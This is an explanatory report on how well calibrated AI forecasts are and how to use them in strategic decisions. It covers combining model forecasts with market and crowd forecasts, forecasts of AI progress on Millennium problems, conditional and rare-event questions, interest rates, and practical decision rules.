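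Part of the gain on heavily traded markets could come from correcting prices that lean towards 50%, not from new information. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) allowed for this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* by recalibrating the existing forecast before making the comparison. They combined it with forecasts from four open-weight models on 4,974 resolved questions. The models had no search access and did not see the existing forecast.

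The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the recalibrated forecast's 0.0757. The combination still scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the recalibrated forecast (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). These scores measure accuracy, although the method also recalibrates the combined forecast.

Tiwari and colleagues estimated separate weights for nine sources of questions. Some sources are markets or human crowds, and the others supply time series, for which a statistical model made the existing forecast.

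| Source | Questions | Existing forecast's Brier score | Combined Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| Human crowds in ForecastBench | 912 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| INFER, a human forecasting platform | 601 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| US economic data | 214 | 0.168 | 0.160 |
| Conflict events | 72 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
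| Weather | 78 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Financial markets | 95 | 0.242 | 0.241 |

Tiwari and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.0732 with separate weights for each source, compared with 0.0743 with one set of weights for all sources. The difference was statistically significant but small. To avoid fitting noise, they moved each source's weights towards the shared ones, going halfway when the source had 50 resolved questions. This is the closest test here of weights by subject, though most of the questions come from markets and crowds that cover many subjects.

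Small gains are what the mathematics predicts. Using one shared weight instead of each group's best weight costs

$$\sum_k \pi_k A_k (\lambda_k - \lambda)^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is a group's share of the questions, $A_k$ is the average squared disagreement between the two forecasts, $\lambda_k$ is the group's best weight and $\lambda$ is the best shared weight. Suppose there are two equally large groups with typical disagreements of 10 points. If the model deserves a weight of 0 in one and 0.4 in the other, the best shared weight is 0.2, and using it costs only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. Errors in estimating the separate weights could easily cost more.

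The models contributed most where few people had forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Busy markets may already reflect most of the information in the models' forecasts. A later test on 1,173 new questions found a similar overall gain in accuracy, but the 95% interval for that gain included zero. Newer models with search might add more than the four in this study.

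### People working with AI

The gains on INFER and ForecastBench's crowd questions came from combining human and AI forecasts with a formula. People can also consult a model before making their own forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant improved people's accuracy even when researchers had prompted it to be overconfident. People may have used facts the assistant supplied without adopting its overconfidence. The gain in accuracy doesn't mean that their calibration improved.

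Consulting the same models could also make human forecasts more alike. Spiro looked for this effect on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than the eventual outcomes could explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

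Tiwari and colleagues found a clearer negative effect in the reverse case, where the model saw the existing forecast before making its own. This roughly halved the improvement the model could bring to a combination, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier scale. Human–AI teams could avoid that loss by recording both forecasts before either side sees the other's.

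## Using AI forecasts in strategic decisions

A company choosing where to build a factory, or a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a pandemic, needs forecasts of events that are years away, rare, dependent on its own choices or without close precedent. Evidence on how well calibrated AI forecasts are is scarcest for these kinds of events. The best AI systems have roughly matched top human forecasters, but on questions that mostly resolve within a year. Their forecasts five or ten years ahead have no track record.

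### What a local error costs

Suppose protection against an event costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10. Without protection, the expected loss is ten times the event's probability, so protection is worth buying when that probability is above 10%. Suppose also that a system forecasts a 5% chance for each of a group of events, and 15% of them happen. Anyone who follows these forecasts buys no protection and loses an average of 1.5 per case, 0.5 more than protection would have cost.

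An equally large error can cost nothing. If the system gives 30% to events that happen 40% of the time, buying protection is right either way. For a protection cost $c$, a loss $L$, a forecast $p$ and a true frequency $q$, the extra cost per case is

$$|qL - c|$$

if the threshold $c/L$ lies between $p$ and $q$, and zero otherwise.

A good overall record can hide expensive errors. Suppose a system gives 8% to two equally large groups of events, and 15% of one group and 1% of the other happen. The pooled forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a user who relies on them buys no protection for the first group and loses an average of 0.5 per case compared with buying it.

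The Brier score doesn't show this loss either, because it in effect averages over users with different thresholds. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, forecasting 5% for events that happen 15% of the time would lose an average of $L(p-q)^2/2$, or 0.05 per case, but the user with a threshold of 10% loses ten times as much.

### Forecasts of AI progress

As an example of underestimated AI progress, Alexander cited the 5% chance that forecasters gave AI of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20,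 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Forecasts made shortly before the Riemann proof were no better. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, though many of them may not have updated their numbers recently. If the chance of a proof were constant over time, a median nine years away would imply about a 0.8% chance in any 40 days. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

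Claude later said its biggest mistake was ignoring what the question implied. Someone who asks whether a famous problem will be solved within 40 days may have heard that it already has been. Strategic questions often contain similar clues. People tend to ask about a bankruptcy at a particular company or a coup in a particular country after seeing signs of trouble there, so the base rate for all companies or countries may be too low a starting point.

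Whether the 5% forecast was a miss depends on the wording of the question. The Clay Institute has withheld the prize for the Riemann proof because its rules also require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, asked when AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem. It counted a problem as solved only when the institute recognized the solution, which can't happen until two years after publication. Dan Mayland gave just 2% for 2027 because of this rule, he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His forecast will probably look right despite both solutions.

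Mayland gave 40% for 2030, while the panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%. Metaculus (2024) opened an even stricter question, which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast was December 2035. Anyone who read these numbers as forecasts of AI's mathematical ability would have underestimated it, even if the forecasters had judged the questions' exact conditions perfectly.

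Even if the 5% forecast counts as a miss, one miss is weak evidence that the system is poorly calibrated. If its 5% forecasts are well calibrated, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent events given 5% will happen. Suppose the alternative is that such events happen 25% of the time. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favor of that alternative by five, so three in a row multiply them by 125. But each event that doesn't happen multiplies the odds by 0.79, so if one event in ten happens, the evidence slightly favors 5%. A list of famous misses can't support this calculation because it omits the forecasts for events that didn't happen.

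Epoch AI reports the results of a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. The results include successful predictions as well as failed ones.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
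| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the six measures of AI progress came in above the median forecast, though two of them only just. By chance alone, at least five of six would land above the median about 11% of the time. The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. The results lean towards underestimation but are far from uniform. Medians can show such a lean, but not whether the stated probabilities were calibrated.

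Older evidence is more favorable to forecasters. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their forecasts "just right" overall. In a more recent example, forecasters again seem to have underestimated progress. In spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the length of software tasks, measured by how long a human expert takes, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

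Even a well-calibrated forecaster can miss many questions at once if they all depend on the same event. Suppose AI progress has a 20% chance of accelerating each year, and ten milestones will all be reached if it does and none if it doesn't. A calibrated forecaster gives each milestone 20%. In one year out of five, all ten happen, and the forecaster seems to have made ten mistakes when there was only one surprise. This explanation becomes less plausible if the misses recur year after year. At 20% a year, three accelerations in a row would have a 0.8% chance, and a forecaster should have raised the 20% estimate well before the third.

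Forecasters may repeatedly underestimate outcomes because they are too cautious about growth. Many people in Epoch AI's survey expected AI revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Language models made a similar error when *ForecastBench-Sim* asked 28 of them to forecast measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. The data don't show whether this error has the same cause as the errors about AI.

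Correcting for past underestimates can also go too far. After the Riemann proof, a real-money market on whether someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the new price an overreaction.

### Rare, conditional and causal questions

Many strategic questions are conditional, meaning they concern what will happen if an organization makes a particular choice. AI systems did worse on conditional questions in an FRI test, and according to Alexander, they seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap.

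FRI's November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* paused eight games of Freeciv and replayed each one 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event. It tested 24 models, mostly at the lowest reasoning settings, and did not compare them with people.

Each model forecast an event, learned one true fact about the game's future, and forecast the event again. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved in the right direction, but they got the size of the revision wrong. On average, revising didn't improve their forecasts at all. The mean squared gap between their revised forecasts and the true probabilities was 0.119, a typical error of about 34 percentage points. Someone who knew each event's ordinary probability but ignored the new fact would have had a squared gap of only 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from not knowing how likely the events were to begin with, rather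 than from mishandling the condition. (This score measures accuracy with luck removed, and combines calibration and discrimination.)

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who needs to know about cause and effect. Alexander gives the example of an election and the economy. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections. The opposition wins 80% of the elections held in a weak economy and 20% of those held in a strong one. Whoever wins, a recession follows 60% of the time after a weak economy and 10% of the time after a strong one. So a recession follows 50% of opposition victories and 20% of opposition defeats. Conditional forecasts of 50% and 20% are perfectly calibrated, but electing the opposition has no effect on the chance of a recession.

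One way to deal with this is to forecast separately for a weak and a strong economy. Alexander points out that an AI system could do so for ten such factors at once, or 1,024 combinations if each factor has two values. That would be impractical for people. However, most of those combinations would never occur, so nobody could check the calibration of the forecasts for them, and the method still fails if it leaves out an important factor.

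Models can account for the effects of some interventions. *ForecastBench-Sim* told models forecasting simulated epidemics that a vaccination campaign would begin the next day. All 23 models that answered every question forecast infections better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but the vaccine's effect was easy to guess. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 cases where published research had established a policy's effects, and found that the models failed when the true effect was counterintuitive. Decision-makers may need the most help with such cases.

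Models can also overestimate the chance of rare events. *ForecastBench-Sim* asked about events in a simulated city that had a true chance of 5% or less. The true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of this gap was unavoidable, because researchers chose the questions using true probabilities that the models couldn't know. Still, if a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10, it is worth buying only when the chance of that loss is above 10%. A user who bought it because of a 15% forecast, when the true chance was 1.5%, would pay 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.15. These forecasts were too high, while the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem was too low, so raising or lowering every small probability would make one of the two errors worse.

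### Interest-rate decisions

Interest rates matter to companies and governments, and AI forecasts of them can be compared with those of a liquid market and superforecasters. In the *Financial Times* test of July 2026, the AI system only matched the market. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, likewise writes that AI systems are neither better nor worse than the market at forecasting interest rates.

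According to Good Judgment, the system listed a market-based tracker and Polymarket as its starting points a week before the September 2025 meeting. A central-bank watcher who already follows market prices would learn little from such a forecast and could easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who starts from even odds and treats a market price of 92% and an AI forecast of 90% as independent evidence would reach 99%. If the AI copied the market, the combined estimate should stay near 92%.

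The case for superforecasters is stronger but still limited. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes a *Financial Times* finding that they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. That percentage doesn't show the absolute size of the difference, and just before a Fed meeting there is often little room to improve on the market. *Fortune* (2026) reported that ahead of the January 2026 meeting, Kalshi traders put the chance of no change at 99%. They were split on how many cuts would follow during the year, which matters more to a company planning its borrowing.

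A few contested meetings can also decide the comparison. If the market was at 92% before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' forecast of 100% beat it by 0.0064 on the Brier score. Had the Fed not cut rates, they would have done worse than the market by 0.154, which is 24 times as much. Forecasting 100% had a better expected score than forecasting 92% only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%. These comparisons measure accuracy, and they cover too few meetings to test calibration at such high probabilities.

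### Who uses AI forecasts

Investment firms have the clearest reason to use AI forecasts, and Bridgewater has built its own system. At a conference in 2026, one startup founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own figures, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even real profits wouldn't show that a system is calibrated on every subject, because a trader can skip the questions the system handles badly.

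Good Judgment uses AI throughout its client work, from writing questions to writing reports, but keeps people involved in the forecasts. It says it hasn't found language models to be as good as its superforecasters in that work, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to a public record by question type. The group, which surveys experts on American democracy, publishes forecasts from three companies' AI systems beside those of its experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can filter the forecasts by horizon and outcome, and resolved and annulled questions stay visible. However, one company's forecasts date from June 16 and the experts' from as late as July 27, so some forecasters had up to six weeks' more news than others. The experts also answered only six of the questions. The page could support a calibration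 record once enough questions resolve.

Without such a record, users must rely on impressions of which subjects AI handles well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a summary of LEAP responses in which many forecasters thought AI excelled at weather, sports and finance but struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse. In the tests on resolved questions, however, AI often did best on geopolitics and worst on sports. Those tests were small, and neither they nor a survey of opinions is a safe guide.

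### Cheap forecasts, shared errors and forecasts that change outcomes

The best argument for using AI forecasts is their low cost. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a human team would cost thousands of dollars and take several weeks. At $8 a forecast, an organization could review 500 risks a month for $4,000, including many that would not justify hiring a team.

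Agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may use similar models and draw on the same articles. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, which its author's movement was working towards. They gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided this was probably not the kind of question they could be trusted on. He may have been right, but without a record of their accuracy on such questions, he couldn't tell whether the forecasts were bad or he just didn't want them to be true. If many organizations use the same few systems, they could also all be unprotected against the same event.

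Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a system correctly gives a cyberattack a 30% chance of succeeding if a company does nothing, and the company then improves its defenses, cutting the chance to 3%. Over many such cases, events given 30% happen 3% of the time, so the system looks badly miscalibrated. Recalibrating it on that record would lower its next forecast from 30% to 3%, and the company would stop defending itself. This problem doesn't arise when the response leaves the probability of the predicted event unchanged, as when a flood wall prevents damage but not the flood. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems that still need new methods.

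Harford adds that making a forecast can be as valuable as having one. Scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and they skip that thinking if they simply ask a machine for a number.

### Working rules

Working out the probability above which action is worthwhile, before asking for a forecast, shows how accurate the forecast needs to be. If protection is worth buying when the risk is above 10%, a forecast of 60% would lead to the wrong decision only if it were more than 50 points too high, so even a system with a poor record may be good enough. A forecast of 8% needs much better evidence behind it, because it would lead to the wrong decision if it were more than 2 points too low.

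That evidence should come from questions with the same subject, horizon and format, in groups chosen before the outcomes are known. In the opening example, 50 independent resolved cases would be enough for a useful check. The chance that six or more of the 50 events happen is about 4% if the system's 5% forecast is right, and about 78% if the true frequency is 15%. A company with hundreds of suppliers might collect 50 such cases in a year, and at $8 each the forecasts would cost $400. A government worried about coups five years ahead would have to wait much longer, and short-range forecasts on the same subject would be only partial evidence.

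When there is no record, it is safer to treat the forecast as the middle of a range. Suppose a system gives 5%, and its user thinks 1%, 5% and 25% are equally plausible values for the true chance. Their average is

$$\frac{1\% + 5\% + 25\%}{3} \approx 10.3\%$$

which is just above the threshold, so protection is worth buying even though the forecast was only half the threshold. If the plausible values are 1.7%, 5% and 15%, the average is about 7%, and it isn't. Only the average matters for this decision, and for a small probability, a range that extends by the same factor in both directions raises it. A user with evidence that the system overestimates rare events should give the low end more weight.

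When an action could change the outcome, the user can ask for one forecast with the action and one without it, then record whether the action was taken. Only the forecast that matches the choice can be scored, but having both prevents a successful precaution from counting as a false alarm. If a market price exists, the user can record it separately and ask for a forecast from a system that hasn't seen it, which makes it easier to tell whether the AI is adding information.
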